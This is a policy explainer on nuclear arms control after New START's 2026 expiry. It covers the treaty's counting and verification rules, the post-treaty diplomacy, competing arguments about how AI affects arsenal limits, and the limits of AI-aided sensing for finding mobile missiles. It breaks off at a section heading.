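# Nuclear arms control after New START: does AI make limits on arsenals harder to negotiate?

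## What New START limited, how it was checked and what followed

The New START treaty capped the strategic nuclear forces of the United States and Russia, the long-range missiles and bombers with which each country can strike the other's homeland. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed it in Prague in April 2010. It entered into force on 5 February 2011 and expired on 5 February 2026, and no treaty now limits how many warheads either country may have ready to fire. The two countries hold about 85 per cent of the world's nuclear warheads, according to Axios' *U.S. and Russia agree to observe New START nuclear pact after expiration* (2026).

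New START expired while armed forces were adopting AI to find targets, interpret sensor data and advise commanders. Analysts disagree about whether AI makes new limits harder to negotiate or easier to verify. Much of the disagreement depends on what the treaty counted and how each government checked the other's count.

### Why rivals accept limits

Nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation. A country has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. American missile submarines on patrol are the usual example. Even if a Russian attack destroyed their home ports and every bomber base and missile silo in the United States, the crews at sea could still fire.

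Counterforce means a nuclear or conventional attack on the enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities. A warhead counts as a counterforce weapon if it is aimed at a missile silo in North Dakota, but not if it is aimed at Chicago. Counterforce worries planners because a sufficiently effective attack would leave the country attacked unable to launch a second strike.

Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear power gains by striking first in a crisis or by racing to build more weapons. Suppose two countries each keep ten missile submarines at sea that the other cannot find. Neither can disarm the other, so neither has a reason to strike first, and an eleventh submarine would add very little. Now suppose each country instead keeps ten missiles, each with three warheads, in silos whose locations the other knows. Four missiles carry twelve warheads, enough to aim at all ten enemy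 silos. Both countries know that firing first might win the war and that waiting might lose everything. The second case is less stable because the weapons might not survive a first strike, even though they are no more powerful than those in the first case.

Limits keep a would-be attacker short of warheads and let each side know what the other has, so that planners need not assume the worst. How well they do this depends on how well compliance can be checked. The oldest method is what diplomats call national technical means, in which a state uses its own satellites and other remote sensors to check a treaty without entering the other side's territory or needing anyone's permission. For example, an American analyst can count the missile hatches on a new Russian submarine from a satellite photograph of the shipyard. These sensors cannot show how many warheads sit under a missile's nose cone,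 and New START's negotiators designed much of their checking system to address that gap.

### What the treaty counted

Article II of the *New START Treaty* set three ceilings for each side. Each could deploy a combined total of up to 700 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs, fired from land), submarine-launched ballistic missiles and heavy bombers, carrying no more than 1,550 warheads. The third ceiling was 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. A launcher is the silo, truck or submarine tube that holds and fires a missile. Without the third ceiling, a government could have kept hundreds of empty silos and loaded missiles into them later.

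Both sides had seven years to meet these limits, which took effect on 5 February 2018. The warhead ceiling was about 30 per cent below the 2,200 allowed by the previous treaty, signed in 2002, and 74 per cent below the 6,000 allowed by the original START treaty of 1991, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

A ceiling of this kind needs a counting rule, an agreement on how many warheads to attribute to each launcher or bomber. For missiles, New START counted the warheads actually on board. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* explains that each deployed heavy bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry. An American B-52 can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles, so ten of them added only ten warheads to the American total but could have carried up to 200. Negotiators accepted this because neither country routinely kept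 nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers, which left inspectors little to count, and because bombers take hours to reach their targets, which makes them poorly suited to a surprise attack.

| Item | Toward the 700 | Toward the 1,550 | Toward the 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile in its launcher | 1 | every warhead on board | 1, for the launcher |
| Nuclear-capable heavy bomber in service | 1 | 1 | 1 |
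| The same bomber at a repair plant | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Empty silo, mobile launcher or submarine tube | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Missile in storage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Warhead in storage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last two rows mattered because either government could keep as many spare warheads as it liked, and many missiles had room for more than they carried. The American Minuteman III carried one warhead under the treaty, although it was designed to carry three. Adding stored warheads to missiles or bombers already in service is called upload, and it is the quickest way for either country to expand its deployed force now that the treaty's limits have ended.

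The treaty did not limit short-range (tactical or theatre) nuclear weapons, of which Russia has far more than the United States. It set no ceiling on missile defences, although its preamble acknowledged that defensive and offensive arms affect each other. It also did not cover two newer Russian weapons, the nuclear-powered Skyfall cruise missile and the Poseidon torpedo. The day after the treaty expired, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, complained about the short-range weapons and the new Russian systems. In *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, DiNanno (2026) argued that New START had covered almost all deployed American nuclear forces but only a fraction of Russia's stockpile.

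### One missile through one year

The checking system had several layers, which are easiest to understand by following one weapon through them. The example here is a hypothetical Russian RS-24 Yars, a solid-fuel ICBM that travels on a large truck and carries several warheads. It left the factory in January 2019, when inspectors were still travelling. The main treaty text outlines what happened next, and a much longer protocol sets the deadlines.

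Russia had to notify the United States at least 48 hours before a missile left the plant. The notice went through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in Moscow and Washington that handle such messages, and gave American analysts time to point a satellite at the factory. The missile came under the treaty as soon as it left. It travelled in a sealed launch canister, and the two governments had agreed to treat any such canister as containing a missile from the day it first left the plant, so that neither could later claim it was empty. The missile also had a unique identifier, a serial number that it kept for life.

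In February the missile went by rail to its base. A transit could last no more than 30 days, and a missile that was not in transit could be kept only at certain kinds of site, such as a base, a storage depot, a repair plant or a test range. Because of these rules, an American who spotted a Yars in an undeclared warehouse would have found a violation without needing to know how many others Russia had.

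When Russia loaded a missile onto an empty mobile launcher, the missile became deployed. This added one to Russia's count toward the limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. If the missile carried four warheads, it also added four to the count toward the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. The count toward the limit of 800 launchers and bombers didn't change, because it already included the empty launcher. Russia had five days to report the change. Twice a year, the two governments also exchanged a full database of their forces, base by base. Each could compare the new database with the previous one and the notifications sent since, and any discrepancy had to be explained.

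New START allowed each side eighteen inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons ("Type One") and eight at places that held only non-deployed ones ("Type Two"). Over the summer, an American team gave short notice that it would inspect a particular Russian base. The inspectors chose which missile to see only after the Russians had told them how many missiles were there and how many warheads each one carried. Russian technicians exposed the missile's front end, with covers over the warheads to hide their design. The inspectors counted four warheads under the covers, which matched the number Russia had declared.

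Each visit checked only one missile, but over repeated visits a government cheating on a scale that mattered had to expect exposure. If Russia had secretly put extra warheads on one missile in ten, and the Americans had inspected ten missiles chosen at random in a year, the chance of catching at least one false entry would have been 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Over three years it would have reached 96 per cent. The real odds were somewhat lower because some of the ten annual visits went to bomber bases.

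New START did not entitle the United States to follow Russia's mobile launchers when they left their garrisons to hide on patrol. Article X forbade both sides to interfere with each other's satellites or to conceal weapons in ways that impeded verification, but it made an exception for cover and concealment at ICBM bases. Under the treaty, the United States learned how many Yars missiles Russia had and which bases they belonged to, but not where any particular missile was on a given night. The two governments gave each other the coordinates of declared sites and agreed to keep them from the public. Much of the later argument about AI is about whether this kind of bargain can still hold.

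Finally, suppose that in December the army picked this missile for a test launch. A missile under test radios back measurements of its flight, called telemetry, and every year the two sides exchanged recordings from an agreed, equal number of launches. The recordings gave each side some insight into what the other was developing, though none of the three ceilings depended on them. For similar reasons, the treaty banned concealing missiles or launchers at test ranges. After the launch, the missile dropped out of the database, and Russia sent one last notification about it.

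The two sides took disputes over the treaty to the Bilateral Consultative Commission, a standing body where either could also raise a new kind of weapon that it thought the treaty should cover.

### From the end of inspections to expiry

Verification of New START broke down in stages. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, according to PBS's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*. In February 2021 the two governments nonetheless extended the treaty by five years, the only extension it allowed. In February 2023, President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying that Moscow could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies openly sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. Putin did not withdraw from the treaty, and he promised to stay within its numerical caps. The United States responded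 by withholding its own data and notifications. For the treaty's last three years, each government said it was respecting the three numerical limits, but each could check the other only through satellites and other intelligence.

On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep observing the central limits for one year after the treaty ended if the United States "acts in a similar spirit", as quoted in Liang's *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension* (2025). The offer covered only the numerical limits. Officials had made clear after the 2023 suspension that the other parts of the agreement would remain inactive, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Says Russia Will Honor New START Limits for a Year* (2025). A month after the offer, Vorontsov (2025), a Russian foreign ministry official, described the proposal to the United Nations as lasting "at least" a year.

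President Donald Trump called the offer a "good idea", but no formal answer followed. At a Senate hearing on 3 February, Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American team that negotiated New START, warned against ignoring it. She said that if the United States began adding warheads, Russia could quickly pull ahead. The Russian foreign ministry confirmed on 4 February that it had received no answer, and the treaty expired on 5 February. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) gives the fullest account of these final weeks.

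### Was there an informal understanding?

On the day New START expired, Axios reported that Trump's envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner had discussed the treaty with Russian officials in Abu Dhabi, alongside talks about Ukraine. Axios said both sides would keep to the treaty's terms for at least six months while they negotiated a new agreement. One American official said this would have to be a "handshake" deal because the law allowed no further extension. Both presidents still had to approve it.

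Officials then gave conflicting accounts. The White House press secretary knew of no such deal. The Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed an "understanding" that both countries would act responsibly and start talks soon, but Fortune (2026) reported him saying it was "hard to imagine any informal extension in this sphere". On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state responsible for arms control, was asked whether the two sides were quietly keeping to the caps. He replied, "I know of no such agreement," according to RFE/RL's *New START*.

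The envoys probably did talk, and some of them probably came away thinking they had agreed on something. The State Department's arms control officials did not take an active part in the negotiations, which may explain why they denied the result. But nobody produced a text, and neither president endorsed one in public. That left a unilateral Russian position. Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told parliament on 11 February that Russia would respect the old limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them, and that it had reason to think the Americans were in no hurry to exceed them.

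Without verification, Lavrov would struggle to know whether the United States was keeping to the limits. Two days after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, pointed out that Putin had offered to keep the treaty's numbers without its definitions or verification. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar at Middlebury College, says American submarines could put to sea with more warheads on their missiles and "the Russians won't know". Each of those submarines had 24 missile tubes, and the US Navy disabled four of them to comply with the treaty, using methods that Lewis believes are fairly easy to undo.

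The missing definitions also leave room for dispute over how to classify a missile. According to Lewis, Putin treats Russia's Oreshnik as an ICBM or an intermediate-range missile as it suits him. New START barred both countries from basing strategic arms abroad, so deploying Oreshnik in Belarus would break the treaty if the missile counts as an ICBM but not if it counts as intermediate-range. While New START was working, the United States could at least have raised the question with the commission.

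### Washington asks for a different treaty

On the day New START expired, Trump wrote on social media that it was badly negotiated and "grossly violated", and that experts should work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". The next day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio set out conditions in an essay, *The Next Era of Nuclear Arms Control*. He wrote that future arms control can no longer be a matter for the United States and Russia alone, because China's stockpile has grown from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads. He also wrote that Washington would refuse to overlook violations for the sake of a deal, and would negotiate "from a position of strength". Yeaw made the case by dividing the three countries' weapons into six categories, strategic and theatre for each country, of which New START had covered two.

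Trump may not have held to this as firmly as his officials did. In January he had told *The New York Times* that including China would be appropriate, "but I would do a deal with Russia without the Chinese". China declined at once. Its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said on 6 February that Beijing would not join nuclear disarmament negotiations "at this stage" because the two largest nuclear powers should make cuts first. Shen also urged Washington to accept the Russian offer.

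In a less noticed part of the speech, DiNanno said the United States kept stored warheads and other non-deployed capacity, and could use it to expand its forces if the president ordered it. Lavrov's moratorium depended on the United States not expanding its forces.

### From spring 2026 to the Shenzhen summit

The next scheduled chance for progress was the review conference of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. Under that 1968 treaty, most of the world renounced nuclear weapons and the nuclear powers committed to pursue disarmament. New START's preamble described New START as partly fulfilling that commitment. As the conference approached, Yeaw had signalled that the United States would press China to negotiate. The conference failed, as those of 2015 and 2022 had.

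Some lines of communication survived. In February the American and Russian militaries agreed to reopen a high-level dialogue suspended since 2021. In June the Russian foreign ministry said that the hotlines still worked and that both sides were keeping to some formal arrangements on strategic stability, according to Moskva 24's *В МИД РФ заявили, что горячие линии между Россией и США продолжают* (2026). These presumably include the 1988 agreement to give notice of missile launches, which Moscow promised in 2023 to keep observing.

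The two sides made no progress on limits. In July Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov accused Washington of choosing an arms race by refusing to keep the old caps voluntarily, as Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026) reported. The six months of the supposed handshake ended on 5 August, when Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) noted that Washington was still declining to talk in the current conditions. Moscow's own statements were also inconsistent. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026) quotes Peskov as saying in late September that negotiations should have begun "yesterday" because they would be long and meticulous. Three weeks later, Vedomosti's October report, also headed *Рябков* (2026), said Moscow saw no basis for resuming dialogue with Washington.

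Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first summit of its kind. Nuclear weapons were on the agenda, apparently because Trump insisted. Their joint "declaration toward peace" repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and said the three countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. It contained no limits and no promise to negotiate any. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that the document gave no time frame, and that Putin had conceded it set no ambitious goals and nobody would have to comply with it. Trump also said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were a good thing.

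Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, traces the sentence about nuclear war to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985. All five recognised nuclear powers adopted it in the White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022), seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. In Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, judges the Shenzhen text weaker than the 2022 statement, which at least named a world without nuclear weapons as the ultimate goal. He also sees nothing new in the promised dialogue, since the same three countries have held regular talks on nuclear matters with Britain and France since 2010, without tangible results on disarmament.

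The day after the summit, Deputy Minister Ryabkov lowered expectations further. Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026) quotes him as saying there were no grounds to speak of starting a formal dialogue on nuclear arms control, whether with the United States alone or with China as well. He allowed that talks among the three leaders might bring a detailed discussion closer, but thought it rash to treat security as a matter of nuclear weapons alone when new kinds of arms were appearing.

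By early December no negotiations had begun in any format. Kimball proposes that, in the meantime, all five powers freeze the size of their nuclear forces and pledge not to upload. Satellites could check much of the freeze, since silos, submarines and bombers are hard to hide during construction. The pledge not to upload would be harder to check, because it concerns the warheads under the nose cones, which nobody has inspected since 2020.

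## Four answers to whether AI makes limits harder

Kimball's freeze would work only if governments wanted it and could verify it, and AI may affect both. Analysts have drawn four main conclusions about how AI affects the prospects for new limits. Some contradict each other, but a person can consistently hold two or three of them.

### AI exposes hidden forces

The exposure argument starts from the hidden weapons that make a second strike possible:

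1. A government will accept a ceiling on its arsenal only if it expects enough of its weapons to survive a first strike.
2. Survival depends heavily on hiding, at sea in submarines and, for Russia and China, also on land with mobile launchers.
3. AI can combine data from many satellites and other sensors fast enough to find weapons that used to stay hidden.
4. A government that expects a rival to find its hidden weapons will want more of them, and will want to reveal less about them.
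5. A treaty requires a cap on weapons and some openness about them.
6. Therefore AI makes limits harder to negotiate.

A government in this position might want more weapons because the number it needs rises with the share an attacker can destroy. Suppose a country wants 20 missiles left after an attack. If the attacker can destroy half of its force, it must start with 40. If the attacker can destroy 80 per cent, it must start with 100, and at 90 per cent with 200. The country needs 20 ÷ (1 − p) missiles, where p is the share the attacker can destroy. A treaty ceiling of 100 would be just enough at 80 per cent but too low at 90, even if the attacker had added no weapons and only improved its sensors. The country would also have a new reason to keep its bases and patrol routines secret, since anything it disclosed might raise p.

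The worry predates current AI. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Lieber argued that more accurate weapons and better remote sensing had undercut the two traditional ways of protecting an arsenal, hardening it and hiding it. Paul Bracken, an emeritus professor at Yale, makes AI central to the argument in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026). He compares the hunt for moving targets to the phone apps that American car insurers offer in return for a discount. The insurer uses location and acceleration data to learn where the driver goes and to tell when a teenage child is driving. Bracken believes that AI, using data from satellite cameras, drones and hacked phones, can now track submarines and many missiles in a similar way.

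In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, takes the argument furthest. He contends that a country with a large lead in AI might become able to disarm its rivals. He expects the effects that matter most for arms limits to come before any country gains that ability. Governments that merely believed their deterrent was weakening would have reasons to build more weapons and to rely more on launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report incoming missiles, before any has landed. The leading country would have no incentive to sign a treaty that helped only the country behind.

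Someone could accept most of this and still expect negotiations. In *The Standstill Conundrum*, Gottemoeller (2021) predicted that the nuclear powers would lose the ability to hide their forces at roughly the same time, 20 or 25 years later. Each additional missile would then be exposed as soon as its owner deployed it. In the arithmetic above, p would be close to 1, and no affordable number of extra missiles would leave 20 survivors. Gottemoeller thinks governments in that position might prefer a bargain, such as an agreement not to target one another's retaliatory forces. Her forecast differs from Pimpale's mostly because Pimpale expects one country to pull ahead, while she expects the nuclear powers to become exposed at about the same time.

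Anyone who accepts the argument's conclusion would naturally favor spending on survival before negotiating, which means more launchers, better decoys and less disclosure. Pimpale doubts that a country behind in AI could keep this up for long, because its rival could counter each new weapon for less than the weapon cost. He accepts that a treaty could in principle cap surveillance satellites, missile interceptors or the computing power used for military research, if the country ahead in AI could be persuaded to join.

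### Satellites and AI can check limits without inspectors

The verification argument treats the same sensors as a way out of the impasse over inspections:

1. Russia will not admit inspectors, so a treaty that depends on them is out of reach for now.
2. Satellites can count silos, submarines, bombers and mobile launchers at their bases, and AI can help sort the images.
3. A fixed counting rule can convert the number of launchers into a number of warheads, so nobody has to look under a nose cone.
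4. Cheating on a scale that mattered would require construction or loading work that satellites would probably detect.
5. Therefore governments can check limits without inspectors, and such limits are easier to negotiate than another New START.

Morić and Korda (2025) make this case in the most detail in *Inspections without Inspectors*. Igor Morić is a physicist at Princeton, and Matt Korda tracks nuclear arsenals at the Federation of American Scientists. Their plan relies on "cooperative technical means," in which each side deliberately exposes its weapons to the other's satellites, for example by opening a silo door at an agreed time. This goes further than national technical means, which do not depend on such displays.

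Morić and Korda's precedent is SALT II, a US-Soviet agreement signed in 1979. The US Senate never ratified it, but both countries observed its limits until 1986, using satellites and other intelligence to check each other's compliance. Morić and Korda argue that this kind of verification is easier now because there are far more satellites, their images are sharper, and radar satellites work at night and through cloud. They concede that their system would at first be less likely than inspectors to catch small violations, and their argument depends on it catching large ones.

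The plan relies mainly on better satellites and would use AI to spare analysts from examining every picture by hand. An algorithm would pick out and count the bombers in a radar image of an air base, then direct a sharper camera to read identifying codes painted on the aircraft. The plan depends less on progress in AI than the exposure argument does, because counting bombers parked in the open is much easier than finding a missile truck in a forest.

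The policy is an interim deal that would keep New START's central limits and restart the exchange of data and notifications. Morić and Korda prefer to leave open whether it would be a treaty or an informal political arrangement, partly because an informal version would not need ratification and might attract other nuclear powers, including China.

### Rivalry blocks agreement, with or without AI

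On the rivalry argument, technology of either kind has little to do with the deadlock:

1. New START was a bargain between two countries with roughly equal forces.
2. China's arsenal is growing quickly, and Washington sees China and Russia as aligned, so no set of ceilings will satisfy all three.
3. A country that faces expanding missile defences will resist a cap on the missiles it needs to get through them.
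4. The war in Ukraine and the wider hostility among the three powers make their leaders unwilling to give anything up.
5. These obstacles would block a treaty even if no armed force had ever used AI.
6. Therefore AI matters little to whether new limits are possible.

Brookings' *The limits of nuclear arithmetic in a tripolar age* gives the clearest account of the problem with ceilings. The United States cannot accept limits that let Russia and China each match its forces, and Russia and China would refuse limits that held their combined forces below those of the United States, Britain and France.

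In theory, a treaty could fall between those positions. Suppose it let the United States and Russia deploy 1,550 warheads each and held China to 1,000. China would not match the United States, and the Russian and Chinese total of 2,550 would exceed that of the three Western powers. But the United States would have 1,550 warheads against 2,550, and China would have to accept third place indefinitely. Any shift in relative strength would give one of the three a reason to reopen the deal. Brookings therefore concludes that equal ceilings would not be stable among three powers.

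Kroenig and Marine (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*. They judge two-party treaties structurally inadequate because US-Russian agreements have collapsed, rivalry has sharpened and they expect China's arsenal to reach 1,500 warheads by 2035.

Missile defence adds a separate difficulty. If Russian planners believed that American interceptors could stop 100 warheads, they would want 100 more to compensate, which a ceiling on warheads would forbid. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* includes a proposal to trade limits on interceptors for limits on offensive missiles.

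These writers state every premise except the one about AI. Brookings mentions missile defences, drones and shorter-range strike weapons as technologies changing the strategic environment, but doesn't mention AI. That omission is only weak evidence that AI is unimportant, though it does show that someone can explain the whole deadlock without it.

Analysts who share this diagnosis recommend different policies. Kroenig and Marine want three-way arms control. Brookings would give up binding ceilings for now but in effect keep part of New START's transparency, with the five recognised nuclear powers exchanging data on their forces and declaring their plans. It would also set political benchmarks to discourage large expansions.

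### AI in nuclear command is the danger

The command argument shifts attention from the size of arsenals to how a war might begin:

1. The purpose of limits is to make nuclear war less likely.
2. War could start by mistake at any level of armament, and AI in warning, targeting and command makes such mistakes more likely.
3. Leaving the final decision to a human does not remove the danger, because software can determine what that person sees and which options they consider.
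4. A treaty that counts only warheads leaves all these uses of AI untouched.
5. Therefore negotiators must restrict AI as well as cap arsenals.

These systems are called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. They consist of the sensors, networks, people and procedures through which governments warn, order and control their nuclear forces. A president might be woken at three in the morning, told that missiles may be on their way, and given ten minutes to choose among three responses. The president would make the decision, as every promise of human control requires, but software would have assessed the evidence and selected the options. A tired person under pressure may also trust the machine over their own doubts, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

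Daryl Kimball is the most persistent advocate of this position. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), he calls keeping a human in the loop necessary but clearly insufficient. He delivered those remarks in July to an assembly of Nobel laureates and other experts, who met at the Vatican and announced their declaration at Rome City Hall (Clarke, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, 2026). In *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), the participants asked for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and, separately, for verifiable reductions in nuclear weapons. They also urged governments to move away from launch on warning, which would give leaders more time whether or not they used AI.

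In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) proposes automated "firebreaks" to stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation, along with regular reports by military officials and independent audits.

### Which of these views fit together

Kimball combines the verification and command arguments. A government can use AI to count bombers in satellite photographs and still keep it out of the choice of targets. By his count, his proposed freeze would cover fewer than 800 strategic launchers each for the United States and Russia, about 550 for China including unfilled silos, and about 96 for Britain and France together. Verification would rely mostly on remote sensors. Kimball also accepts part of the exposure argument, warning that AI surveillance of nuclear forces could tempt governments to strike first or build more weapons, but he still thinks a freeze is worth having.

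The rivalry and command arguments are compatible too, because AI could have little influence on whether governments sign a treaty and still make an accidental war more likely. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, comes close to holding both. Researchers in its project on AI and nuclear risk start from the view that the war in Ukraine and American concern about China's buildup were key factors in blocking an extension of New START. They doubt that Cold War arms control can be adapted to three nuclear peers, but they consider AI in the nuclear domain one of the more promising areas for cooperation because worry about AI has already created diplomatic momentum.

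Kimball presents the launcher freeze as a first step that could improve the conditions for an understanding on AI, whereas Perry World House hopes that nuclear diplomacy can build on existing interest in AI. The choice matters because, if the rivalry argument is right about warhead limits, tying AI restrictions to them could make both fail.

People who see rivalry as the main obstacle can also support satellite verification, and Brookings does suggest new monitoring technology where inspections are politically impossible. The two sides disagree about how much it would achieve. Morić and Korda identify Russia's refusal of inspectors as the key issue, so on their view, removing inspections from the deal should make it much easier to reach. If rivalry is the main obstacle, removing inspections would solve only one problem, and China's buildup and American missile defences would remain.

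The exposure and rivalry arguments both imply that negotiations will fail, so the present deadlock is not evidence for one over the other. A political thaw would be a better test. If Washington, Moscow and Beijing settled their main disputes but still refused to disclose anything about their mobile missiles, that would favour the exposure argument. The two arguments also overlap on missile defence. Pimpale expects AI to make interceptors much cheaper, and if it does, AI will be partly responsible for an obstacle that supposedly has nothing to do with it.

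Exposure and verification conflict most sharply, because the same image has opposite effects under the two answers. Suppose a satellite photographs a Russian base and software finds nine missile trucks. An American treaty analyst is satisfied because the count matches the nine that Russia declared. The same image also gives an American targeting officer the positions of all nine trucks.

Morić and Korda reply that the host would control much of what the satellite saw. Russia could put large markings on its launchers at base and remove them before patrols. The pictures are also more useful to a verifier than to an attacker, since the count may stay accurate for weeks but the positions are out of date as soon as the launchers drive away. A defender of the exposure argument would answer that software can learn how the launchers behave from hundreds of such pictures. And a treaty that protects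 satellites from interference, as New START did, protects them whether they are used for verification or targeting.

Political scientists had described this problem before anyone applied it to a successor to New START. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle to arms control is the need for monitoring that proves compliance without endangering the country that complies. Vaynman (2021) extends the point to AI and small satellites in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*. She argues that a technology's effect on arms control depends on how much it lets a government learn without the other side's help, whether governments can show that they control what monitoring reveals, and how far the technology weakens concealment. By that reasoning, AI could help a treaty that covers bombers on open runways and damage one that covers missiles in forests.

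### The factual questions that divide them

- **Can AI-aided sensors find mobile missiles and submarines reliably enough to support an attack?** The exposure argument needs this to be true, or at least for military planners to believe it. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the 80,000 Hours podcast that an attacker would have to find every weapon at the same moment, which is a far harder task than finding most of them.
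- **Does the information that proves compliance tell an attacker anything new?** If a rival's satellites can already see as much without a treaty, refusing to sign one protects very little.
- **How well can satellites count launchers and warheads when nobody visits?** For warheads, much depends on whether both sides would accept a counting rule or expose what is under the nose cones.
- **What does AI in warning and decision support do to a government's appetite for limits?** It might make leaders more nervous and readier to fire early. It might also give them better warning and more time, in which case the command argument loses much of its force.
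- **Would the three governments agree to limits if AI were not a factor?** The rivalry argument rests on the answer being no.
- **Could anyone verify a restriction on AI in nuclear command?** A satellite can photograph a silo, but it cannot see which program is running on a computer inside a command bunker.

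## Can AI-aided sensing find mobile missiles and submarines?

To destroy a mobile missile launcher in a forest, an attacker has to detect it, identify it as a launcher rather than a timber lorry, track it until a weapon can arrive, and hit it. To escape retaliation, the attacker has to do this to every launcher within the same few minutes. AI could help at each stage, but more at some than at others.

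AI probably helps most with identification. In their interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, made the case for AI before arguing against it. The United States probably gathers more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can look at. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so anyone can collect photographs and train a program to recognise them. A program that could rule out most of the countryside would leave an attacker much less ground to search and bomb.

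Software can also fuse signals, or combine weak clues from different sensors. A burst of radio traffic near a road junction proves little on its own, as does a blurred radar echo from a long vehicle there, but together they may justify a closer look. The software can then direct a sharper sensor to the junction. Once someone confirms that the vehicle is a launcher, a tracking program can work out which roads the launcher could have reached since it was last seen.

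All of this depends on having a working sensor overhead at the right moment. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that darkness and cloud leave satellite cameras with a usable view of the land for about 30 per cent of all hours. They checked a year of weather at two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that cameras could have seen all four at once less than 1 per cent of the time. Radar works in darkness and through cloud. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes collected along a satellite's path into a detailed picture, which is useful for finding parked vehicles. A separate moving-target mode detects vehicles by a slight shift in the frequency of their echoes, but loses them when they stop.

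Even rare mistakes add up when a program examines a whole country's traffic. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that a program that mistook only 0.01 per cent of other vehicles for launchers could produce about 100 false targets for each real one. That figure implies roughly a million other vehicles per launcher. If the program had to consider only heavy trucks, and there were 10,000 of those per launcher, the same error rate would give one false target for each real one. A second sensor could cut the number of false targets further if it made different mistakes.

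The defender will try to make both sensors fail together. In an American test reported in 2021, Air Force image-recognition software trained on slanting views of a single missile was given near-vertical views of several. It was right about a quarter of the time but reported 90 per cent success. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, so the score is a poor guide to current systems, but a defender can still cause the same kind of failure by presenting software with images unlike those it was trained on. China could keep its best camouflage and decoys in storage during peacetime, so that American engineers would have no pictures of them to train or test their software on.

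### Why better detection makes a ceiling look low

The share of a force that an attacker can destroy, called *p* earlier, equals *dk*, where *d* is the probability that the attacker finds a given launcher and *k* is the probability that it destroys a launcher it has found. The share that survives is 1 − *dk*. The illustrative values below fix *k* at 0.9 and assume that a government wants 50 launchers left after an attack.

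| Chance of finding a launcher (*d*) | Share that survives | Launchers needed to keep 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | about 91 |
| 0.7 | 37% | about 135 |
| 0.9 | 19% | about 263 |
| 1.0 | 10% | 500 |

Raising *d* from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the surviving share from 55 per cent to 19, so the government needs about 263 launchers instead of 91. The rise from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 44 launchers to the requirement, and the rise from 0.7 to 0.9 adds the other 128. A treaty ceiling of 150 would satisfy this government at 0.7 but leave it with fewer than 30 surviving launchers at 0.9.

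The attacker needs a different calculation, because it cares about the chance that no launcher survives. Suppose it has a 0.99 probability of destroying each of 100 launchers, independently of the others. On average, one launcher survives. The chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the attacker has an almost two-in-three chance of facing at least one launcher that can still fire. To be 90 per cent sure of destroying them all, it would need a probability of about 0.999 against each. If one weapon has a 0.9 chance of destroying a launcher, the attacker would need three weapons per launcher and would have to find every launcher.

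Real failures would often happen together, though. A new kind of decoy might fool the software everywhere at once, and one stolen patrol schedule might expose a whole regiment. In an extreme case, the attacker's system would work perfectly 99 times in 100 and fail completely the other time. Each launcher's chance of destruction is still 0.99, and the expected number of survivors is still one. But the attacker now has a 99 per cent chance of disarming its enemy and a 1 per cent chance of facing all 100 launchers.

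Anyone who uses the 37 per cent figure to show that a first strike cannot work therefore assumes that the failures are independent. Knowing this doesn't help the attacker much, because it would still have to be confident that the chance of total failure was 1 per cent and not 20. As Winter-Levy points out, nobody can rehearse such an attack against the real targets.

### Published attempts to estimate the odds

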